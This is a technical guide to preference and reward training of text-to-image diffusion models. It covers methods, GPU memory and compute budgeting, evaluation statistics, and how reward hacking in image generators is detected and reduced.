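The gradient points toward the change that raises the reward model's score fastest, whether or not a person would notice or like it. Researchers construct adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, in much the same way. Clark and colleagues showed the connection by rewarding Stable Diffusion when a classifier labeled its images of mice as cats. The model learned to generate mouse-shaped animals with cat-like textures.

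Ordinary rewards have such gaps too. In the aesthetic runs, the images improved at first, then converged on a few near-identical pictures. Training on PickScore raised HPSv2 by less than a quarter as much as training on HPSv2 itself did. Some of that difference comes from the different tastes the two scores represent, but some is probably reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning exploits the same gaps more slowly, because an error must appear in a sampled image before it can be reinforced, whereas a gradient can lead there from an image that doesn't yet show it. The gradient-trained model isn't necessarily worse if training stops at a sensible point. With HPSv2.1 as the reward on FLUX.1-dev, Liang and colleagues measured an increase in HPSv3 score from 13.5 to 14.8 with DanceGRPO and to 15.8 with LeapAlign. However, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 have related training data, so they may share some errors.

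LeapAlign stops rewarding an image once its score passes 0.55. The trained model averaged only 0.41, so the cap can have affected few images, and the results provide little evidence about whether capping prevents reward hacking.

### Reward Score Matching

In April 2026, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, showed that many reward-based methods minimise the same kind of loss. "Score" here means the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy latent, which is a rescaled version of what the denoiser predicts. For the KL-penalised objective, the ideal score at each noise level is

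$$s^*(x_t) = s_{\text{ref}}(x_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t(x_t),$$

where $V_t(x_t)$ is, roughly, the final reward to expect from that latent. Nobody can compute this gradient exactly, so each method substitutes an estimate $\hat\Psi_t$ of the last term and fits the denoiser to it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[C_1(t)\left(\|s_\theta - (s_{\text{ref}}+\gamma(t)\hat\Psi_t)\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\|s_\theta-s_{\text{old}}\|^2\right)\right]$$

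The factors $C_1$ and $\gamma$ set how much each noise level counts, and $C_2$ holds the model near the version that generated the images. Most of the difference between methods is in $\hat\Psi_t$:

| Method | Estimate of the ideal correction |
|---|---|
| ReFL | reward gradient at a one-step estimate |
| DRaFT-$K$ | reward gradient from the finished image, for the last $K$ steps only |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | final reward times the noise added at that step |
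| TempFlow-GRPO | the same, averaged over six branches |

The equivalence concerns the form of the loss, and two methods with the same form can still perform very differently. Gradients taken at one-step estimates have little random error but are badly biased at the noisiest steps, where the estimate is blurry. Reinforcement learning gives unbiased gradients, but they become very noisy at the cleanest steps. Lee and colleagues show that existing methods mostly compensate by giving less weight to the steps where their gradients are biased or noisy. The formula doesn't cover Diffusion-DPO, and DiffusionNFT is closely related but doesn't fit it exactly.

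They used the analysis to redesign several methods. For GenEval, they gave TempFlow-GRPO more branches at the noisiest steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.97 with about a fifth of the original's estimated training compute. The factor of five is rough because they read the original's results off a published plot instead of rerunning it.

For methods that use gradients, Lee and colleagues computed the gradient at the finished image instead of at a blurred estimate, and gave the noisiest steps more weight. Rewards then rose substantially faster on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, at a similar distance from the original model. FlowBP-Sparse uses much the same idea, which makes it more credible that a finished image and a shortened gradient are a good combination. Lee and colleagues also found that two earlier methods gain almost nothing from the extra networks they train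 to correct their bias. None of the redesigns removes reward hacking.

### Choosing among the three families

For models that generate in a few steps, *FewStepRL* (2026) recommends using reward gradients wherever the hardware allows. In its mixed-reward tests on images, two methods that use them reached the highest training rewards. It makes the same exceptions as above, for rewards without a gradient and for decoders or reward models that are too large, as is often the case with video. The recommendation is also reasonable for ordinary image models, provided someone looks at the images during training, because the reward score will keep rising after the images start to get worse.

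| Available data | Reward | Hardware | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| many human comparisons between images at least as good as the model's own | none needed | the least: training generates and decodes no images | fixed pairs |
| prompts | a learned score with gradients | memory for one or more denoising steps, the decoder and the reward model together | reward gradients, starting with ReFL or DRaFT-LV |
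| prompts | a learned score too large to backpropagate through | compute for many images per update | reinforcement learning |
| prompts | a rule for counts, positions or spelling, alone or with a learned score | compute for many images per update | reinforcement learning |
| prompts | any score | enough to generate one set of images, but not to keep generating | fixed pairs made from the best and worst image for each prompt |

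## Fitting the run into memory and compute

Preference training needs several times as much GPU memory as generating images with the same model. Besides the weights, training must store gradients, optimizer state and the denoiser's activations, and often a reference model and a reward model.

### What fills the memory

Take full fine-tuning of SDXL's U-Net, with 2.6 billion parameters, in 32-bit numbers. For every parameter, the Adam optimizer needs the weight, its gradient and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each of these numbers takes 4 bytes, so the total is

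$$2.6\times10^9 \times 16\ \text{bytes} = 41.6\ \text{GB}.$$

Frozen networks need memory only for their weights, which can be stored in 16-bit precision at 2 bytes each. The reference copy of the U-Net therefore adds 5.2 GB. SDXL's two text encoders have 817 million parameters in total (Podell et al.), which adds another 1.6 GB.

A rank-32 LoRA adapter on all of the U-Net's attention projections has about 46 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the denoiser. Only these need gradients and running averages:

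| | Full fine-tuning | Rank-32 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen denoiser, 16-bit | – | 5.2 GB |
| Trained weights, 32-bit | 10.4 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Gradients | 10.4 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 20.8 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Reference model, 16-bit | 5.2 GB | none |
| Text encoders, 16-bit | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Total before activations | 48.4 GB | 7.6 GB |

The adapter needs no separate reference model because switching it off restores the original denoiser. At rank 128, its weights, gradients and averages would take 3 GB instead of about 0.7 GB, which is still less than the frozen denoiser takes.

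The table leaves out activations, which grow with the number and size of the images. An adapter does much less to reduce them, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers. A pair loss needs activations for both the winning and losing images at once. The passes through the reference model need no gradient, so each layer's activations can be freed as soon as the next layer has used them.

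The autoencoder has few weights, but decoding a large image takes a lot of memory for intermediate results. Reward models vary a lot in size. PickScore's CLIP network has about a billion parameters, which take 2 GB in 16 bits, while HPSv3's 7 billion take 14 GB.

### Ways to save memory

Adam's running averages take up the most memory in a full run. Adafactor, another optimizer, replaces the average of squared gradients with one number per row and one per column of each weight matrix. A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix then needs 2,560 numbers instead of 1,638,400. Adafactor usually omits the other average, so SDXL's 41.6 GB falls to about 21 GB, but its estimate of how far to move each weight is cruder. Wallace and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and switched to Adafactor for SDXL to save memory. A less drastic option is 8-bit Adam, which keeps both averages but stores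 each number in about one byte, so they take 5.2 GB instead of 20.8 GB. Hugging Face's trainer for AlignProp, the reward-gradient method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, had a setting for it.

At Diffusion-DPO's learning rates, storing the trained weights in 16 bits would stop the training. These optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning rate or less in each update, and for SDXL that rate was about $8\times10^{-9}$. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats are $1.5\times10^{-5}$ apart, so the update is lost to rounding. In 32 bits, the gap is about $2\times10^{-9}$, small enough for the update to register. Most programs therefore use mixed precision, which keeps the trained weights in 32 bits and runs the denoiser in 16. This saves time and activation memory, but doesn't reduce the memory needed for the trained weights.

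Reinforcement learning is sensitive to rounding for a different reason. It compares the likelihood of each denoising step before and after an update, and rounding can change that ratio even when the weights have not changed. The effect is largest in the last steps, where the sampler adds almost no noise. Liu and colleagues recommend fp16 over bf16 for their Flow-GRPO code, since bf16 rounding is eight times coarser. FLUX doesn't produce valid images in fp16, probably because some internal values exceed the format's maximum of 65,504, so it has to run in bf16. For bf16 runs, Liu and colleagues recommend training only on the noisier steps.

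They also give a useful test for new code. With one batch per round and an update immediately afterward, the model that made the images is identical to the one in training, so every ratio should be exactly 1. If any ratio differs from 1, the sampling and training code differ somewhere. A difference in batch size can be enough to cause this, because Stable Diffusion 3 gives slightly different outputs for different batch sizes, so their program uses the same size in both phases.

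AlignProp uses gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the backward pass instead of storing them. A backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to the total. With an adapter, the increase is closer to half because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights. For a large denoiser at full resolution, the memory saved is usually worth the extra computation.

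Caching saves memory and time. Once the program has stored the vectors from frozen text encoders on disk, it can remove the encoders from the GPU. For SDXL, the main vectors for one prompt take about 0.3 MB, so Pick-a-Pic's 58,960 prompts need about 19 GB of disk. If the image pairs are fixed, the program can cache their latents too. An SDXL latent has 65,536 numbers, and the dataset's 851,293 pairs would take 223 GB, or less if the program stores repeated images only once. The program can't randomly crop images during training if it uses cached latents, or train the text encoder if it uses cached text vectors. Reinforcement learning can cache only the text, because it generates new images each time.

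*Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching the text vectors and removing the encoders when training FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward. On eight H200 GPUs, peak memory fell from 61.1 to 53.1 GB per GPU, and the time per training step fell from 144 to 83 seconds. The time saving is surprisingly large, because encoding a prompt once should take little time compared with running a 12-billion-parameter denoiser over many steps. The uncached version probably encoded the same prompts repeatedly. A program that avoided this repetition would gain less speed from caching but save about the same amount of memory.

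Sharding divides memory use among GPUs that would otherwise each hold a full copy. On 16 GPUs, dividing all of SDXL's 41.6 GB leaves 2.6 GB on each, but the GPUs must send each other the weights of every layer during every pass. Dividing only Adam's averages leaves 22.1 GB on each. If that fits in memory, it is the better choice because it needs far less communication between GPUs.

Switching off an adapter gives the original model, which can then serve as the reference without extra memory. However, some methods compare the trained model with a recent version of itself, such as the moving reference of Kang and colleagues or the old copy in DiffusionNFT. For these methods, a second adapter can store the older weights, which takes 0.2 GB at rank 32.

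### Assembling a large batch

A single preference pair gives a very noisy gradient, because the person who labeled it may have chosen carelessly and the loss measures the pair at only one random noise level. Averaging over more pairs divides the gradient noise by the square root of their number, so a batch of 2,048 pairs has about 45 times less gradient noise than one pair.

No GPU holds 2,048 pairs of SDXL images at once. Wallace and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs with one pair on each. Each GPU processed 128 pairs in turn and added up their gradients before the program updated the weights:

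$$16\ \text{GPUs}\times 1\ \text{pair}\times 128\ \text{accumulation steps} = 2{,}048\ \text{pairs}$$

Accumulation takes time but no extra memory, because each new gradient is added to the same stored sum. Eight GPUs could process the same batch with 256 accumulation steps, but each update would take twice as long. One of the paper's runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 2,000 updates with this batch size, processing about 4.1 million pairs, or almost five passes over the dataset.

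Their learning-rate rule gives, at $\beta = 5000$,

$$\frac{2000}{5000}\times 2.048\times10^{-8} = 8.192\times10^{-9}.$$

The constant is exactly $10^{-11}$ times the batch size, which suggests that Wallace and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch. Proportional scaling would give a rate of $1.0\times10^{-9}$ for a batch of 256 pairs. For Adam, many people scale with the square root of the batch size instead, which gives $2.9\times10^{-9}$. A short trial at both rates is safer than trusting either rule. Both rates are much too low for an adapter. Wallace and colleagues also increased the rate gradually over the first quarter of training.

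A Flow-GRPO batch consists of whole groups and contains 1,152 images in the standard setup. With 24 GPUs, each GPU generates 48 images per round, for example in six smaller batches of eight. With eight GPUs, each would generate 144 images in 18 smaller batches. The recommended settings accumulate gradients over half of the smaller batches, so each round produces two updates.

### The cost of generating and training on a group

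The natural unit of cost for online methods is one pass of one image through the denoiser. Guidance doubles the number of passes. For a group of 24 images:

| Denoising steps | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 passes | 480 passes |
| 40 | 960 passes | 1,920 passes |

A full round of 48 groups at 10 steps with guidance takes 23,040 passes, compared with 92,160 at the 40 steps of normal use.

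Generation is the smaller part of the work if the method trains on every denoising step. After the 480 passes that generate a group, Flow-GRPO runs the trained denoiser another 480 times to compute the new likelihoods and, with a KL penalty, the reference model 480 times. The backward pass takes at least as much compute as 480 more forward passes, which brings the total to the equivalent of at least 1,920 per group, at most a quarter of them for generation. A Diffusion-DPO update on 2,048 pairs needs 8,192 forward passes, half of them through the reference model. A Flow-GRPO update on 24 groups needs about 35,000 forward passes, about four times as many, and must also decode and score the images.

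Training on fewer steps therefore greatly reduces the compute needed. Liu and colleagues added a variant called Flow-GRPO-Fast, which adds noise and trains at only one or two steps of each path. Using two steps cuts the passes for the update to a fifth and the group's total from 1,920 to about 770. The images in a group also share the steps before the noise enters, so the program can compute those once for all 24. On PickScore, training on two steps worked at least as well as training on all ten, while training on one was slightly worse. Liu and colleagues also recommend leaving out guidance in both training and use, as DiffusionNFT does, which halves the remaining passes.

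### Training at a lower resolution

Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images of 512 by 512 pixels, though the model can generate images of 1024 by 1024 and larger. At 512 pixels, the transformer processes 1,024 latent patches instead of 4,096, so most layers need a quarter of the computation. The part of attention that compares every pair of patches needs a sixteenth.

The same weights work at both sizes, so what the model learns about layout, counts or spelling at 512 pixels should largely carry over. Fine texture is less certain to carry over, because much of it appears only in the larger image. Training at a higher resolution wouldn't necessarily help, because PickScore shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, so its score barely reflects the quality of fine detail in a 1024-pixel image.

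The lowest practical training resolution depends on the base model. Stability AI built Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for sizes from a quarter of a megapixel, or about 512 by 512, upward. SDXL is less suited to low-resolution training because Podell and colleagues finished training it at about 1024 by 1024. Its U-Net also takes the intended image size as an input, so an adapter trained only at 512 would receive an unfamiliar value when used at 1024. With either model, it makes sense to generate some test images at the final size throughout the run, and to finish with a short training stage at that size if the detail suffers.

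### Sharing GPUs between the three jobs

In the simplest arrangement for online training, every GPU generates images, scores them and updates the model in turn. No GPU has to wait for others to finish a different stage, but the reward model takes up GPU memory even while idle. Moving it to CPU memory between rounds frees that space, but the transfers take time.

The alternative is to give the reward model its own GPU. The *Quickstart* for verl-omni, an open training framework, describes a small setup for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in which two GPUs generate images and update a LoRA adapter while a third runs the reward model. The images are only 384 pixels wide and are generated in 10 steps. A separate GPU suits large vision-language judges, which might not fit beside the denoiser. With a small scorer such as PickScore, the third GPU would be idle most of the time and more useful for generating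 images.

Separating the scorer also helps when reward models depend on conflicting versions of the same software, as they often do. The Flow-GRPO code therefore runs some reward models, including GenEval's detector, as separate servers with their own installations.

Larger frameworks also separate generation from training. verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* uses a dedicated generation engine to train Qwen-Image on one machine with four GPUs, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the judge. Such an engine can generate images faster, but it needs the new weights after every update, and its rounding may differ from the training program's, in which case the likelihood ratios don't start at 1. Hugging Face's *Releases* describe the same problem in language-model training, where the company's software corrects for it using a capped ratio of the two programs' likelihoods.

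### Reported hardware and GPU-hours

Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 GPUs, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, so each day of training took 576 GPU-hours. Reported totals for other runs differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they cover different things:

| Run | GPU-hours | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AlignProp, early Stable Diffusion | about 3 | reaching a set HPSv2 reward on four A100s |
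| DDPO, early Stable Diffusion | about 92 | reaching the same reward |
| TextCraftor, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 2,300 | the whole run |
| Flow-Factory, FLUX.1-dev | about 18 | 100 steps on eight H200s, with cached text |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The last row is the most useful for planning a run on a large current model. At that pace, 1,000 steps would take about 184 GPU-hours, or 23 hours on the eight GPUs. Without the cache, they would take 320 GPU-hours. An H200 does more computation per hour than an A100, so comparing GPU-hours across years understates how much computation the newer runs use.

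### Software in 2026

Older tutorials recommend TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training and reinforcement learning, but this advice is out of date. Hugging Face removed TRL's DDPO and AlignProp trainers in version 0.24. Its *TRL* page now describes a library for language models and lists no trainers for image diffusion. Hugging Face's *Reinforcement learning training with DDPO*, part of the manual for its image-generation library Diffusers, still refers readers to the deleted trainer. Someone who wants to repeat an old DDPO experiment can install TRL 0.23.1, the last release before the removal, but there is little reason to start a new project on it.

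Diffusers remains the common foundation, supplying the models, samplers and adapter code to which other projects add preference losses. The Flow-GRPO code builds on it and by November 2025 supported Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and several editing and video models. It also has scripts for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using either stored or newly generated images, so you can compare training on pairs with reinforcement learning in one installation. Adding a model means adapting its sampling code and a training script. Liu and colleagues suggest first setting the sampler's added noise to zero and checking that the images look normal, then training without a KL penalty to see whether the reward rises.

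Flow-Factory separates these parts more strictly. The user chooses the model, training method and rewards in a configuration file, and can switch from Flow-GRPO to DiffusionNFT by editing one setting. It also supports AWM, which multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by each image's advantage. If several rewards use the same network, Flow-Factory loads it only once. Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with all three methods, and PickScore rose each time. This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't exactly reproduce the original results, since the main Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

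X-GenGroup was still developing *Flow-Factory* in April 2026, when it announced support for a model that generates video with sound. Flow-Factory is probably the easiest starting point for a new run on FLUX or Qwen-Image, because trying a second method takes little work. The original Flow-GRPO code is better for checking a result against the published one.

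## Checking the result and catching reward hacking

Preference training changes the model to raise one score, so that score is a poor measure of whether the images improved. A better check uses prompts and judges that were not used in training, with more than one image per prompt.

### An evaluation anyone can run

Test prompts should be set aside before training starts. A broad public set, such as PartiPrompts or the 200 prompts of DrawBench, shows whether general ability has suffered, and prompts from the intended use show whether training helped there. Any test prompt that also occurs in training, even in a slightly different form, should be removed. Liu and colleagues treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as one prompt when they separated their GenEval training and test prompts. Checkpoints should be chosen on a separate small set of prompts, because the best of twenty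 checkpoints owes part of its lead to luck on the prompts used to select it.

The original and trained models should use the same sampler, number of steps, resolution and starting noise for each prompt, with the random seeds fixed in advance. A model trained to work without guidance, as in DiffusionNFT, may produce harsh images with it, while the original model produces poor images without it. In that case it is fairer to run each model at its own best guidance weight, provided the original's weight is tuned as much as the trained model's.

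Human judges should not know which model made which image, and the left-right order should be random. It helps to ask separately how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks, since training often improves one while worsening the other. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used separate questions for text accuracy and visual quality, but the judges were the paper's own authors, who may recognise their model's style without a label. Outside judges are better, and collecting several votes per pair, as in Diffusion-DPO's human study, reduces the effect of careless judges.

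A vision-language model is a cheaper judge, but its choice can depend on which image it receives first. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore runs every comparison twice, once in each order, and averages the results.

Variety needs a separate measurement. For each of perhaps 50 prompts, generate eight or more images from different seeds, convert each image into a feature vector $e_i$ with a general vision network such as DINOv3, and average the distance over all pairs:

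$$D = \mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right)$$

A diversity score means little unless it is compared with the original model's score on the same prompts. A higher score isn't always better, because broken images also differ from each other. Laying out the images for one prompt in a grid takes a minute and often shows the problem sooner than the score does.

### How many prompts are enough

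If a model wins a share $p$ of comparisons on $n$ independent prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a win rate of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 9.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 3.0 with 1,000. The result with 100 prompts barely excludes 50 per cent, the win rate expected if the two models were equally good. A win rate of 55 per cent needs about 380 prompts to exclude that possibility.

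Collecting more votes on the same prompts helps less than collecting the same number of independent votes, because judges tend to agree about a given pair. With $n$ prompts, $m$ votes per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between votes on the same prompt, the votes are equivalent to about $nm/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For 100 prompts with five votes each and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 votes count as about 227, and the margin is 6.4 points instead of the 4.3 that the formula gives for 500. The easiest way to account for this correlation is to resample whole prompts at random, with all their votes, and see how much the win rate varies.

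*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) computes its margins by resampling prompts in this way. It also repeats an experiment with five different sets of starting noise, and no metric differed significantly between them. Such repeats measure random variation from sampling, but a second training run would be needed to measure the variation from training.

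Published user studies sometimes rest on fewer comparisons than their descriptions suggest. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study with 300 prompts and ten annotators. All seven reported win rates match a whole number of wins out of 93, which suggests that each rests on 93 comparisons. If so, the lowest win rate, 61.3 per cent, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The win rate against the original model, 76.3 per cent, is still clearly above half.

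Two trained models should also be compared directly with each other. If one beats the original model 60 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, each on a separate set of 100 prompts, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, which is too large to show which model is better.

### Why a gain on the training score is weak evidence

If a model makes 24 equally good images for a prompt and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring image will score about 1.9 points too high on average. Training that reinforces such images teaches the model to reproduce whatever caused the error. A second scorer with unrelated errors would show no gain, but one whose errors correlate with the first scorer's at 0.7 would show a gain of about 1.4 points, even though the images are no better.

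Scorers trained on similar data share errors. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored pictures of faces with the neutral caption "a photo of a face". More attractive faces tended to get higher scores from four preference models: PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS. Several of these started from CLIP, which did not show the pattern, so the paper attributes it to the preference training. An image model trained on PickScore could therefore raise its HPSv3 score as well by drawing prettier faces for every prompt.

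A model can improve on one scorer without improving on others. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a version that generates images in few steps, on HPS alone. The trained model's images beat the original's on HPS for 88.3 per cent of prompts, but on CLIP for only 37.1 per cent. The images beat the original's on all four scorers in the test for just 8.0 per cent of prompts. Ba and colleagues propose reporting this last figure, the joint domination rate, together with the share of prompts on which every score gets worse. Both are useful because an average can hide a large gain on one scorer and small losses on the rest, but they can't reveal a fault that all the scorers miss.

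For a model trained on a learned preference score, sensible checks include a scorer trained on different people's choices, an object detector, a text reader and a human comparison. If the results conflict, the human comparison should take precedence.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues demonstrate reward hacking on a current model most clearly. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards, with and without the KL penalty, and rated its images for DrawBench prompts with scorers not used as training rewards. One of these scorers, DeQA, is a vision-language model that grades distortion, damaged texture and similar faults.

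| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| written text | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| written text | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
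| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval runs have equal GenEval scores, but their DeQA scores show that the run without a penalty severely damaged image quality, while the penalised run stayed close to the original model. The same happened with written text, but less strongly.

The PickScore runs failed differently. Without a penalty, every score in the row was higher than the original model's, but the images settled into one style and different seeds gave nearly the same picture. No scorer in the table could have detected this, because each rates one image at a time. The collapse follows from the objective, because without a penalty the best strategy for any prompt is to generate only the highest-scoring image.

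Liu and colleagues also stress that the penalty has an effect early stopping can't have. It changes the course of training by discouraging every departure from the original model that doesn't raise the reward enough, while early stopping only selects a checkpoint from the unpenalised run. In their runs, the penalty led to better images at the same reward, but training took longer and some prompts still showed reward hacking.

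Image variety lost during reward training may be recoverable. *ReNFT* (2026) compared reward-trained models on a shared set of starting noise. On PickScore prompts, their images had a recurring colour tone and crowded compositions, and often showed a single female subject. A repair stage restored different poses, settings and compositions across seeds without reverting to the original model. The paper concludes that training had suppressed these kinds of image without deleting them.

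### Which rewards cause which artefacts

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues traced particular faults to particular rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, on four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Diffusion models may fail in somewhat different ways, but people use the same kinds of rewards for Stable Diffusion.

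HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated images that matched the prompt less closely. The detector and the matching model led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the centre. These scenes are easy to recognise but less varied and less realistic. All the rewards also caused structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which one image had such a fault and the other did not. They counted how often each scorer gave the sound image the higher score, with half a point for a tie:

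| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Given DeQA's result, a good DeQA score in the Flow-GRPO table doesn't rule out defects such as a third arm.

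This explains why combining rewards only partly helped. Training on HPSv2 and the detector together gave steadier gains than training on either alone, but a weighted sum can penalise a fault only if at least one scorer detects it. The colours stayed too strong because the combined training still favoured raising the HPSv2 score.

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, needs only about 200 example images. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer yes or no to whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay fixed while an automatic procedure rewrites the prompt, using examples that the model gets wrong with the current wording. The final prompt covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate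 surrealism.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and had GPT-4o grade the images on the WISE benchmark. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, which scored 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics before training:

| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
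| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but aesthetics fell somewhat wherever HPSv2 was involved. On the 7-billion-parameter model, HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. With the other rewards, ArtifactReward also improved the larger model's realism, but less than it improved the smaller model's. A human comparison would strengthen the result. ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer, so a model trained for long enough could produce artefacts that it misses, and someone would then have to collect new examples and tune the question again.

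### GARDO penalises only suspicious images

The ordinary KL penalty holds back every image, including those whose high reward is deserved. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image they compute the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, $w(R)$, and subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers:

$$U = w(R) - \tfrac12\left(w(R_1)+w(R_2)\right)$$

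The other two are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which aren't part of the reward. Suppose an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on spelling, but only 20 per cent on aesthetics and 30 per cent on ImageReward. The last two average 0.25, so $U = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, a sign that the model may have made the picture uglier to get the spelling right. At first, only the tenth of images with the highest $U$ receive the penalty, and this share adapts during training.

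GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one after 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

These are the results after 2,000 steps on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

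| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, although its HPSv3 score still ended slightly below the original model's. The diversity figure is less convincing because the training term and the measurement both use DINOv3 features. On DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised diversity only from 11.8 to 14.6, far below the original model's 21.8.

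The comparison with the ordinary penalty is also somewhat unfair. That run computed advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. GenEval rewards vary by much less than 1 point, so skipping the division shrinks the advantages and makes the same penalty weight relatively stronger.

Leaving out the division is a separate remedy that is easy to try but not enough by itself. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that scorers such as HPSv2.1 give nearly equal scores to all images for one prompt, so the division mostly magnifies trivial differences. But in He, Ye and colleagues' GenEval runs without a penalty, removing the division raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

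### GRPO-Guard repairs the clipping

Clipping should stop an update from pushing the model too far toward any one image. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in Flow-GRPO it fails for exactly the images with positive advantages. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the old model's predicted mean for a denoising step minus the new model's, and $\epsilon$ the noise that the sampler drew. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

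$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt h}.$$

The second term is positive as often as negative, but the first is never positive, so most ratios fall below 1. For an image with a positive advantage, clipping takes effect only when the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, which never happened in the measured runs. Ratios below $1-\varepsilon$ occurred mostly at the last step, where the sampler adds little noise and the ratios vary most.

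GRPO-Guard cancels the first term and rescales the second:

$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt h\left(\log\rho_t+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

The corrected ratios are centred on 1 and vary by similar amounts at every noise level, so one clipping range works for all steps. The method also divides each step's loss by the step length $h$. Together these changes reduce the difference in gradient size between steps from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

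Neither the original nor the corrected runs used a KL penalty. Quality here is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1:

| Model | Reward | Task score, original | Task score, corrected | Quality, original | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | written text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
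| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | written text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

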